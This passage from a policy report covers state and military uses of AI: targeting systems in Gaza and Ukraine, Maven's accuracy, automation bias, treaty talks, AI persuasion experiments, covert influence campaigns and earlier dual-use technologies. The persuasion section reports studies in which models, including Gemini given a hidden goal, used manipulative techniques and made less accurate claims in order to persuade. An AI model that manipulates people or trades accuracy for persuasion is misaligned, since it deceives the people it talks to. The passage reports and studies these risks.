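According to six intelligence officers who spoke to Abraham, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It was trained on data about known members and identified people who resembled them. Early in the war, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The length of such a list depends on the army's cutoff score, so a commander can add targets by lowering the cutoff, without improving the software.

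The officers said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly checking that the target was male. At that rate, one reviewer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

They also said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found about 90 percent to be correct, after which the army approved wide use of the lists. If the same error rate held for the whole list, it would have wrongly included about 3,700 people. The staff checked whether each person belonged to an armed group, but not whether an attack on that person would be lawful or whether the person was at home when the bomb fell.

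The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said the output was not a list of people it could attack. It also said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law.

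The reply accepts that a database exists but disputes what it does, and gives no error rate or review time of its own. The officers' accounts agree on the main points, but they come from a small group who chose to speak to a critical magazine, and no outsider has seen the system.

The evidence on how fast the Gospel produces targets is firmer. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said on the record in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine had produced 100 in one day. He was referring to the May 2021 war, which took place a month after the European Commission first proposed the AI Act.

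### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI is most important for targeting in small drones, during the last few hundred metres of flight. An operator steers the drone by video, but jamming or low ground often cuts the signal just before impact. With terminal guidance, the operator marks a vehicle on the screen before the signal is lost. Software then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone into the vehicle.

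Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation of this kind raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so a unit that had needed eight or nine drones per target could manage with one or two. In July 2025, the drone software company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits under a Pentagon contract.

Finding a target is harder than following one. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting detects fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is consistent with Bondar's figure, which describes a case where a person has already found the tank.

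A drone with terminal guidance counts as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, but a software update that let it look for any tank in an area would make it an autonomous weapon. Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, reportedly has some ability to choose targets itself. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that forces in a few places have used armed drones that strike independently, but that such drones are not in wide use.

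### What anyone has tested

Parts of each system have been tested, but the known results are old, partial or second-hand. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'* reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys are known to confuse the system, and that officials said accuracy could also drop below 30 percent in desert like that of western Iraq.

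Much of Iran is desert too. But the data predate the war by at least two years, and the software has very likely improved since. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the system overlooks four tanks out of ten, which leaves the enemy with some tanks, or labels four buses out of ten as tanks, which gets the people on them killed.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons may not cover Maven, and the department's trials of Claude tested the model, not the complete system. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often Maven and its users together pick the wrong target.

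Civilian tests of a general model cover some of this. If evaluators have measured how often a model invents facts when it summarises long documents, an officer who reads its summaries of intelligence reports can use that finding. Tests of how well it follows instructions or reads images also help. But the usual tests don't cover three things that matter to a targeting officer.

Machine learning models often do much worse on data unlike their training data, even when a person would consider the difference trivial. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Enemies also paint decoys and hide launchers to deceive such models. Civilian evaluators have neither the classified battlefield images nor the decoys for testing the models.

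Time pressure can also weaken human review. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations a day, and 20 are wrong. Reviewers with ten minutes for each recommendation might catch 18 of the errors, leaving two wrong strikes to go ahead. With 20 seconds for each, they might catch only 5, leaving 15, even though the model is the same. The slower review would take about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. The faster one would take less than six hours, so an understaffed team has a strong incentive to choose it.

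### Deference to machine advice

The remaining gap is how far users defer to the machine, a tendency researchers call automation bias. It can turn human approval into "a mere formality", in the words of Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, whom Klare quotes. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, also sees a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review", according to Albergotti.

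The danger predates modern AI. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later found that the Patriot was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust its software.

Experiments suggest that deference to AI varies with experience. In a 2024 study in International Studies Quarterly, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave the same way, a user base that doubles in eight months could be a problem, because many of the new users will know a little about AI. But the participants were civilians at home, and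 no lives depended on their answers.

A useful test of Maven would therefore insert false recommendations and measure how many of them trained officers reject under realistic deadlines. The Pentagon may have run such tests, but it hasn't published any.

### Growth without migration

Targeting strongly fits all three versions of the forecast. Armed forces have the most capable targeting systems and account for nearly all use of such systems, and no outside evaluator is known to have tested the complete systems. But none of this required anyone to escape civilian regulation, since Project Maven began seven years before the AI Act entered into force.

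Pressure from employees, rather than the law, once moved this work from one company to another, though the customer stayed the same. Democracy Now! recounts that Google, an early partner in Maven, left after more than 3,000 of its workers signed a letter of protest, and Palantir took over.

The language models in Maven came from the civilian market, so they had been through whatever civilian tests their developers ran. This may change. A senior official told Harper that the Pentagon can't use commercial data centres to train models on classified data, and that it wants Congress to pay for government-owned ones under a programme called AI Arsenal. Targeting models trained there would have abilities that civilian evaluators had not seen.

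### How much discipline war supplies

One argument for considering this the most worrying part of the forecast is that a targeting error can kill someone immediately, and the same fault can recur across thousands of strikes. A family in Minab also has no contract with Palantir under which to sue, as a bank would with the supplier of a bad model. Hudson objects that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public accounting after AI-assisted strikes cause grave civilian harm.

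Defenders of the current arrangement reply that war already has rules and incentives that civilian AI lacks. The law of armed conflict requires forces to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive, and to take feasible precautions. It applies even if an AI law exempts the software. Commanders can face prosecution for ordering unlawful attacks or for ignoring those their subordinates carry out. Armies also want weapons that work, since a missile that hits a school instead of an enemy launcher fails to destroy its target.

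Militaries have a stronger incentive to avoid missing real targets than to avoid killing civilians by mistake. A force soon learns that it missed a launcher, because the launcher fires, but it may never learn that its database wrongly listed a shopkeeper it killed as a militant. The legal incentive has a similar gap, because a war crime generally requires intent or recklessness, and an officer who reasonably trusted approved software may have had neither. Outside lawyers can still examine a strike, as Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) do in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, but only afterwards and from public evidence.

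The Pentagon's recent conduct also weakens the claim that armed forces discipline themselves. In 2022 it launched a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and it ended the programme in 2025. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that current and former officials told ProPublica the policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one. Central Command has tightened its procedures since Minab, which shows that it does respond to failure, but it did so only after a disaster that drew worldwide attention.

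### The talks in Geneva and the military AI summits

No treaty specifically restricts AI in targeting. The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. An expert group finished three years of work on autonomous weapons on 4 September 2026. The next step was a conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, where seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed to start negotiating rules.

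*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference agreed to work on "an instrument" by 2028 but did not decide whether it will be binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank overnight. Russia reportedly refused the word "negotiate", which became "elaborate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared. Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks.

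Some observers now want a process outside the CCW in which no single country would have a veto. This could produce a treaty faster, but the countries that build most of the weapons could decline to take part.

The REAIM summits on military AI cover decision support as well as weapons but produce only voluntary commitments. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, Reuters reported. The United States and China did not sign, although the United States had endorsed the document from the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024.

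Even a binding CCW treaty might not affect the systems that select the most targets today. Under the expert group's provisional definition, a weapon is autonomous only if it engages its target without human intervention, so Maven would remain outside the treaty as long as an officer approves each strike, even after only a brief review.

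## Persuasion tools

In text conversations, commercial AI models now change people's minds more than champion debaters do. Several governments run covert influence campaigns and want to use AI to expand them. But there is less reason to expect persuasion tools than hacking tools to concentrate in the least regulated deployments, because civilian rules hardly restrict persuasion and a developer would gain little by reserving it for customers exempt from those rules.

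### The parts of a persuasion system

To turn a neighbouring country's public against a defence treaty, a government would need audience data, messages, invented personas to post them, a way to reach people, and a way to measure whether opinions change.

A frontier model improves the messages most. It can hold thousands of conversations at once in the local language and answer each person's objections. It also helps with the personas by writing believable life stories and keeping them consistent. It helps with the data by sorting millions of posts by what their writers fear or resent.

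AI helps less with reaching people and measuring the effect. To reach people, a government needs accounts that social media companies don't delete and readers who stop scrolling. To measure the effect, it has to compare people who saw the messages with similar people who didn't. Likes are easier to count, but they don't show whether a post changed anyone's mind, because thousands of them can come from people who already agreed with it.

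### How persuasive the models are

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, people who talked to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved 11.8 points towards the position it argued for. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a short written message from the same model.

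People's views of politicians seem harder to change. In a study published in Nature, more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the chatbot shifted people's views by a couple of points, still more than he would expect from a campaign advertisement.

Newer experiments compare AI with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. In the same study, professional fundraisers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to get participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla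 and Le, 2026) compares chatbots with a campaign video. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses.

| What the researchers measured | Change after talking to AI | Change after human persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a policy, on a 100-point scale | 12.9 points | 8.3 points (elite debaters) |
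| Share who support in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants | 20.3 points | 13.5 points (campaign video) |
| Average gift out of £1 | 21.3 pence | 6.6 pence (professional fundraisers) |
| Share who sign a real petition | 12.8 and 19.7 points, in two experiments | Not measured |

The models beat the debaters largely because they wrote faster. A debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words almost instantly. A model limited to human speed and length only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

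### Training, size and accuracy

The Science experiments suggest that a model's persuasiveness depends more on its training than on its size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power as the largest ones they tested would be 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o, which probably differed only in their later training, were 3.5 points apart. If persuasiveness depended mainly on size, only a few companies and states could have the most persuasive models.

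The researchers also trained models to persuade. Using 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how far each person's opinion moved, they trained a version of GPT-4o to predict which reply would be most persuasive. This "reward model" then chose among at least 12 draft replies at each turn. It raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that had already received extensive training from their developers gained only 0.6 points on average.

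In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concludes that people can fine-tune very small, widely available models to match massive proprietary ones. A small model did match one, but with a commercial reward model picking its replies, and the training required tens of thousands of conversations with measured results. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect by itself. An intelligence agency could probably build the reward model from an open-weight model instead, but the experiments didn't test this.

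Persuasion training also made the models less accurate. The most persuasive instruction told them to argue with facts and evidence. Under it, 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining all the most effective methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

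However, the models became more persuasive by making more claims, whether or not the claims were true. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it became no more persuasive. The 2026 debating study found that participants could barely tell true claims from false ones, so a persuader has little to lose in the conversation by being careless about accuracy. A company still has a reputation to protect, but a covert campaign can abandon a persona that is caught lying.

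Tailoring messages to individuals, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average in the Science experiments. Other researchers have found larger effects. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a study of 900 people in which GPT-4 had a 64.4 percent success rate when it knew personal details about its opponent. The studies used different methods. Whether tailoring works matters for states because some are paying for detailed profiles that may not make their messages much more persuasive.

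### From paid surveys to real publics

The participants in these experiments were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, while a foreign agency has to find people who will talk to a stranger about politics for ten minutes. If it messaged a million people and 1 percent of them held a full conversation, a 13-point shift in each of those people would move average opinion across the million by only 0.13 points.

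Much of the effect also fades. When researchers in the debating study contacted participants again five to 10 months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Repeated contact with the same people might make the effect last longer, but the study didn't test that.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimated that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning, but ordinary campaigns were much easier to expand. The study used older models that were no more persuasive than advertisements, so the chatbot's cost per voter may be lower now, though finding willing listeners is still difficult.

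*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), based on experiments with 3,600 people in the United States and Britain, warns that dislike of AI persuasion could limit its reach. Covert campaigns can avoid that problem by presenting their personas as human. This would help them more with starting conversations than with changing minds, since Chen and colleagues found a chatbot equally persuasive whether it claimed to be a person or said it was an AI.

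In the petition experiments, the methods that changed the most opinions weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A state that wants a protest may therefore gain more by using AI to mobilise sympathisers than to convert opponents. Most experiments would miss this because they measure only attitudes.

### What developers have to test

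OpenAI once counted persuasion among the severe risks it tracked, along with hacking, weapons and model autonomy. Fortune (2025) reports that the company had promised not to release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) reduced the tracked categories to three and left persuasion out. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for users and by investigating misuse.

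Experts disagreed about the change. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, accepts some of the revisions but objects to dropping persuasion entirely. But the old test was seriously flawed because, as Chen and colleagues point out, OpenAI relied mainly on people's ratings of how persuasive a message seemed, which rarely match how much it changes anyone's mind.

A few months later, the EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, partly reversed the decision by requiring providers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a provider must keep reducing a risk until it is acceptable. But the provider decides what is acceptable, and the code sets no limit on how persuasive a model may be. California's SB 53 does not cover mass political persuasion.

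Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed tests a developer has published. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. In the study, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either discussed public policy, money or health with Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards. The model had a hidden goal, and in one version of the test the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques.

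Gemini used manipulative techniques when told to, and it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. But the number of techniques it used didn't consistently predict how often it succeeded, so evaluators have to test a model on people rather than just count suspicious phrases in its output. Results also differed between countries, so a test in Britain may reveal little about a campaign in Taiwan.

Chinese researchers have tested persuasion too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises experiments on nine controversial topics in which more capable models were much better at changing people's opinions. These results suggest that general ability matters more than the experiments in *Science* imply.

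Outside evaluators are unusually active in this field. Several of the researchers behind the Science, debating and petition experiments work for Britain's AI Security Institute, and they tested models from the main American developers. But none of these studies tested a complete influence system, such as a network of fake people who post for months without revealing any agenda.

### What weak rules do to the forecast

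Civilian rules would push persuasion towards armies and intelligence agencies only if developers withheld it from the public. That would be hard to do, because a model persuades by supplying relevant information quickly, which also makes it useful to students and office workers. In the first of Chen, Kalla and Le's experiments, the models agreed to argue for the assigned position in every conversation. An agency that wants an articulate advocate can therefore use an ordinary model. It might need a special version to run fake personas, but the main obstacle to that is companies' own policies.

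Europe's ban on manipulative AI is the most likely exception. Akbulut and colleagues explain that it covers subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A European intelligence agency could lawfully use an exempt system to do something the act forbids companies to do. The ban could therefore lead a firm to sell a particularly manipulative product only to the state, though no such case seems to be publicly known.

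Civilian rules on AI persuasion are weak, so any growth in state use of it is better explained by causes other than those rules. This also makes persuasion a rough comparison for testing the forecast on hacking. If civilian rules cause AI hacking to move from civilian to state use, state use of AI hacking should grow faster than state use of AI persuasion after the rules take effect.

### American campaigns and requests

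In June 2024, Reuters revealed a secret US military campaign to discredit China's Covid-19 vaccines. It began in spring 2020 in the Philippines, where Reuters identified at least 300 fake Twitter accounts. The military later told Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East that the vaccines might be forbidden because they could contain pork gelatin. Contractors helped run the campaign, which ended in mid-2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Reuters reported no use of generative AI.

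Nobody has published a measurement of the campaign's effect. The Philippines had a low vaccination rate, but many Filipinos already distrusted vaccines after an earlier scandal over a dengue vaccine. The campaign also shows how a check on exempt deployments can be removed without any AI law. According to Reuters, at least six senior State Department officials objected, but a 2019 order by the defence secretary had allowed commanders to bypass them.

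In 2022, the Stanford Internet Observatory and the research company Graphika examined similar campaigns that used covert pro-American accounts, some with computer-generated faces. Most posts received no more than a handful of likes or retweets, and only 19 percent of the accounts had more than 1,000 followers.

American special operations forces have since asked for better tools. In a request that The Intercept published in 2024, they sought technology to create convincing online personas with photographs and video. In a 2025 document that The Intercept obtained, they sought teams of AI agents to expand influence operations, as well as simulations of whole societies for testing messages. These systems would be purpose-built, perhaps using commercial or open-weight models. The documents don't show what the forces bought, and no results are known.

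### GoLaxy and the Chinese market

The best documents on a Chinese programme come from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University published the leaked files in *The GoLaxy Documents*. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes 399 pages covering almost every part of a persuasion system. The company collects millions of social media posts, builds psychological profiles and uses AI to create personas that adapt to their targets. The files included dossiers on 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress.

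GoLaxy built its own system but uses models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose main models are open-weight. It therefore doesn't need an American company's permission, and no developer can monitor how it uses the models.

Sources disagree about how far GoLaxy has got. Goldstein and Benson say in a Salt Lake Tribune essay (2025) that it is already running such operations. Defense One (2025) reports campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan but no public confirmation that the government directly controls the company. GoLaxy denied the claims. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) reports that researchers found GoLaxy's fake accounts at an early stage of development, and that fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing.

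These accounts can all be partly true, since a company can run simple campaigns while testing a more ambitious system. Sales documents tend to exaggerate. A dossier on a member of Congress shows that GoLaxy collected information, but not that any persona contacted that person. Nobody has published evidence that the company changed anyone's opinion.

GoLaxy is one of many such firms. Ohlberg traces the industry to Chinese officials' fear of online criticism at home, and to a 2016 directive that required government bodies at all levels to respond to it promptly. Hospitals, courts and universities became customers. This demand is far older than any law on frontier models. Models such as DeepSeek's now help these firms with foreign languages, which used to limit their work abroad.

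Some Chinese campaigns use American products instead. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One produced comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity bills. OpenAI could find and ban both groups because they used its service.

### Russian campaigns

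Russian operators have used all three kinds of tool. In July 2024, the US Justice Department disrupted a network of 968 accounts on X that ran on Meliorator, software built to create fake personas. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that two Russian campaigns were using its models, but it found no sign that AI had brought them a meaningfully larger audience.

CopyCop, a network of fake news sites, moved from commercial models to open-weight ones. The security company Recorded Future reported in 2025 that it was running its own uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3. This looks like migration, but no civilian law on testing seems to have caused it. Western developers ban covert influence operations and look for them, which gives propagandists enough reason to switch to models they run themselves.

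Wack and colleagues (2025), writing in PNAS Nexus, examined a Russian-linked outlet before and after it adopted generative AI. The outlet then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment the new articles were about as persuasive as the old ones.

More output doesn't guarantee more influence. A 2023 study in Nature Communications examined Russia's Twitter campaign during the 2016 American election, before generative AI. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. AI personas that hold conversations could have more influence than those accounts, but outsiders may have trouble finding out whether they do. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) notes that the US government has been cutting back its efforts to expose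 foreign campaigns.

### Limits on influencing a domestic public

American law restricts whom the government may try to persuade. The Pentagon may not spend money on propaganda inside the United States unless Congress has specifically authorised it. Another statute bars covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media. The State Department may not use its funds to influence American opinion, although since 2013 it has been allowed to show Americans material it made for foreigners.

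These rules are hard to apply online. A persona aimed at Filipinos on X can also reach Filipino Americans, and a false story can spread to the United States without anyone in the military intending it. The covert-action ban depends on what officials intended, which outsiders can rarely prove.

China makes no comparable distinction. Ohlberg describes a part-time network of 20 million volunteer commentators, organised through the Communist Youth League, and an industry that still focuses mainly on domestic opinion. Chinese agencies also monitor Western platforms, partly because Chinese citizens and emigrants use them.

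The American limits protect Americans but not the Filipinos in the vaccine campaign, who were citizens of an allied country. The limits also don't require anyone to test how persuasive or accurate a tool is before using it abroad.

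## What happened with earlier dual-use technologies

Governments have long let soldiers and spies do things they forbid or regulate for everyone else. Encryption, nuclear technology, software flaws and small drones have all had different rules for civilian and security uses. For each, it helps to ask whom the civilian rules covered, who had the most advanced capability, whether the rules were the reason, and how the capability later spread. Security agencies often had the best technology, but mostly because they had started earlier or spent more. The best-measured case of rules pushing an activity toward less regulated firms is mortgage lending, where tighter regulation of banks caused much of the growth of their less regulated competitors.

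### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. Armed forces had to deliver huge numbers of keys safely, which was slow and expensive. James Ellis, a researcher at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, got the idea for a way round this from a wartime Bell Telephone report. It described a phone system in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, so the caller needs no key. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls working out that the same principle could protect written messages. He set out the proof in a secret paper in 1970.

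Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson soon found others. One of Williamson's methods lets two people agree on a key over a line that anyone can tap. Suppose Alice and Bob publicly choose the numbers 3 and 17. Alice secretly picks 6, raises 3 to the sixth power, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, 15. Bob secretly picks 7, does the same and sends 11. Alice then raises Bob's 11 to the sixth power, Bob raises Alice's 15 to the seventh, and each divides by 17. Both get a remainder of 8, which becomes their key. With numbers hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who saw every message couldn't work out the key in any reasonable time.

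Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976 without knowing about GCHQ's work. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described the RSA method, which is essentially Cocks's, in April 1977. GCHQ was therefore six years ahead on the basic idea and about three years and four months ahead on RSA. It didn't officially disclose its discoveries until 1997, according to NSA's profile of Diffie.

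GCHQ got less from its lead than the public did from the rediscovery. In *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier argues that the British didn't think of digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and became essential to online commerce. Ellis's history doesn't mention them. Schneier also argues that the British never saw their invention as a solution to the problem of managing keys, but he seems to be wrong about this, since Ellis describes the burden of managing keys as his starting point. Robert Hannigan (2016), in *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as GCHQ's director, admitted that the agency had not been "instinctively keen" to share with academics. He credited the technology's later importance to researchers working in secret and in public, and to the companies of the emerging internet.

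Ellis was trying to solve a military problem, and no civilian rule had pushed the discovery into GCHQ. The restrictions on publication applied to him but not to the academics who overtook him.

### Differential cryptanalysis and export controls

American security agencies kept another discovery, now called differential cryptanalysis, secret for longer, although a private company had used it. In the early 1970s, a bank asked IBM to protect data sent between cash machines and a central computer. IBM's work led to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The IBM team already knew that differential cryptanalysis was a powerful way to attack such ciphers.

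An attacker using this method gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a known way. The cipher mixes the same key into both messages, so the key cancels out when the attacker compares them. If some differences between the encrypted messages appear more often than chance predicts, the attacker can work out parts of the key.

Coppersmith (1994) explains in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* how the team protected the cipher. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds using small lookup tables. The designers chose tables in which any given change in the input would produce any particular change in the output at most a quarter of the time. They also arranged the rounds so that an attack exploiting such changes would involve many tables. An attack involving 19 tables would succeed at most once in about 275 billion tries, assuming the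 tables behaved independently. Outside researchers later estimated that breaking DES this way would take about 160 trillion chosen messages.

The IBM team knew the method by 1974. Outsiders began working it out in 1988 and started publishing it in 1990, about 16 years after IBM knew it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had kept its design principles secret to avoid revealing a technique that gave the United States an advantage over other countries. Coppersmith, who helped design DES and acknowledges his strong opinions about it, says the secrecy hid a strength rather than the deliberate weakness many people suspected.

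The NSA's influence on DES was only partly protective. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, IBM's earlier cipher had a 128-bit key, which IBM reportedly cut to 56 bits after talking to the agency. Banks and other civilian users therefore got a cipher with hidden protection against one attack, but with a shorter key that anyone with enough computers could more easily find by trying every possibility. They had no way to judge this tradeoff, much as AI developers today can't inspect the NSA's classified hacking benchmark.

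Americans could use any encryption at home, but the government treated encryption exports as munitions. It generally allowed companies to export commercial products with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so DES, which used 56-bit keys, had 65,536 times as many. Companies said making separate products for American and foreign customers was impractical, so the export rules could also weaken the products Americans bought. The NSA, which advised on export licences, also had an interest in reading foreign messages.

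Export controls on encryption widened an existing gap between governments and the public. They slowed the sale of strong encryption but didn't stop researchers from catching up with governments. In 1996, President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more lenient system, and by 2000 companies could export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review.

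Public research has since supplied much of the government's own encryption. In a worksheet, the NSA (2021) approves published algorithms for information classified up to top secret. Stern (2026) lists newer algorithms for protecting national security systems against quantum computers, all from the civilian standards agency NIST.

### Nuclear weapons plants

Nuclear technology comes closest to the division that the AI forecast assumes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an outside body, licenses civilian reactors, while the Department of Energy, which makes nuclear weapons, has regulated itself. Ponangi and Lutz (2025), of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, explain that any "person" needs a licence from the Commission for activities involving a reactor. The law's definition of a person leaves out the Department of Energy and its contractors. New York's RAISE Act similarly exempts government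 bodies, but not their contractors.

The most advanced weapons technology was always exempt from civilian licensing. The United States built atomic bombs before it had civilian nuclear power stations, and no civilian licence has ever allowed a company to sell a bomb. The licensing rules therefore can't have moved weapons work to the government, but they did affect who checked the nuclear plants.

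GAO's *Department of Energy* (2002) traces the department's self-regulation to 1946 and describes repeated failures to end it. After inspectors found serious safety problems in 1989, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced in 1993 that the department would accept outside regulation of worker safety. A panel recommended in 1995 that outsiders regulate essentially all aspects of nuclear safety at its sites, and in 1996 the department set a ten-year timetable for the change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the federal workplace safety agency then ran trial inspections and concluded that they could regulate the department's science laboratories. In 1999, Secretary Bill Richardson abandoned the plan, citing costs and regulatory uncertainties.

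The cost of outside regulation looks small. The NRC estimated that regulating ten science laboratories would take about 22 staff and $4.5 million a year once the system was running. The laboratory contractors interviewed supported outside regulation, provided the department reduced its own supervision. Battelle, the largest, said safety and environmental work took up a third to a half less of the budget at its externally regulated private laboratories. GAO hadn't verified these figures, but thought outside regulators would be more effective and could cost less.

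Weapons sites raise a harder problem, because an outside regulator could delay work that the government considers urgent. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board used this argument to defend Congress's 1988 decision to make it an independent adviser without regulatory powers. The board had an interest in defending that decision, since a regulator could have replaced it. Britain's experience partly weakens the argument. Within two years, Britain moved much of the oversight of two nuclear defence research sites to outside regulators. British officials told GAO that safety and public trust had improved and that workers felt freer to raise concerns.

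The Hanford site in Washington State, which began making plutonium for American bombs during the Second World War, shows how much damage a weapons programme can leave behind. According to GAO's *Hanford Cleanup* (2026), about 55 million gallons of waste containing 128 million curies of radioactivity remain in 177 underground tanks. *What is tank waste?*, by Hanford Challenge, a group that campaigns for a safer cleanup, reports that 67 tanks have leaked and that at least a million gallons have been lost into the ground. The Energy Department estimates that finishing the cleanup will cost between $364 billion and $589.4 billion and take until 2086, according to Tri-Cities Business News.

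Self-regulation was probably only one cause of the contamination. Much of the waste dates from the 1940s to the 1980s, when officials gave priority to producing plutonium and environmental law was weaker or absent. Comparing Hanford with a licensed reactor would also be unfair, because American power stations don't extract plutonium from spent fuel on anything like Hanford's scale. In the trial inspections of the 1990s, which allow a fairer comparison, inspectors found that the laboratories needed few changes to meet NRC standards and that workplace safety problems were only slightly more common than the national average. But they looked mostly at science laboratories, where work is less dangerous than at plutonium plants.

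Nuclear technology later moved in both directions between military and civilian use. The first large American civilian power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, used technology developed for navy ships. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

### Software flaws and the theft of EternalBlue

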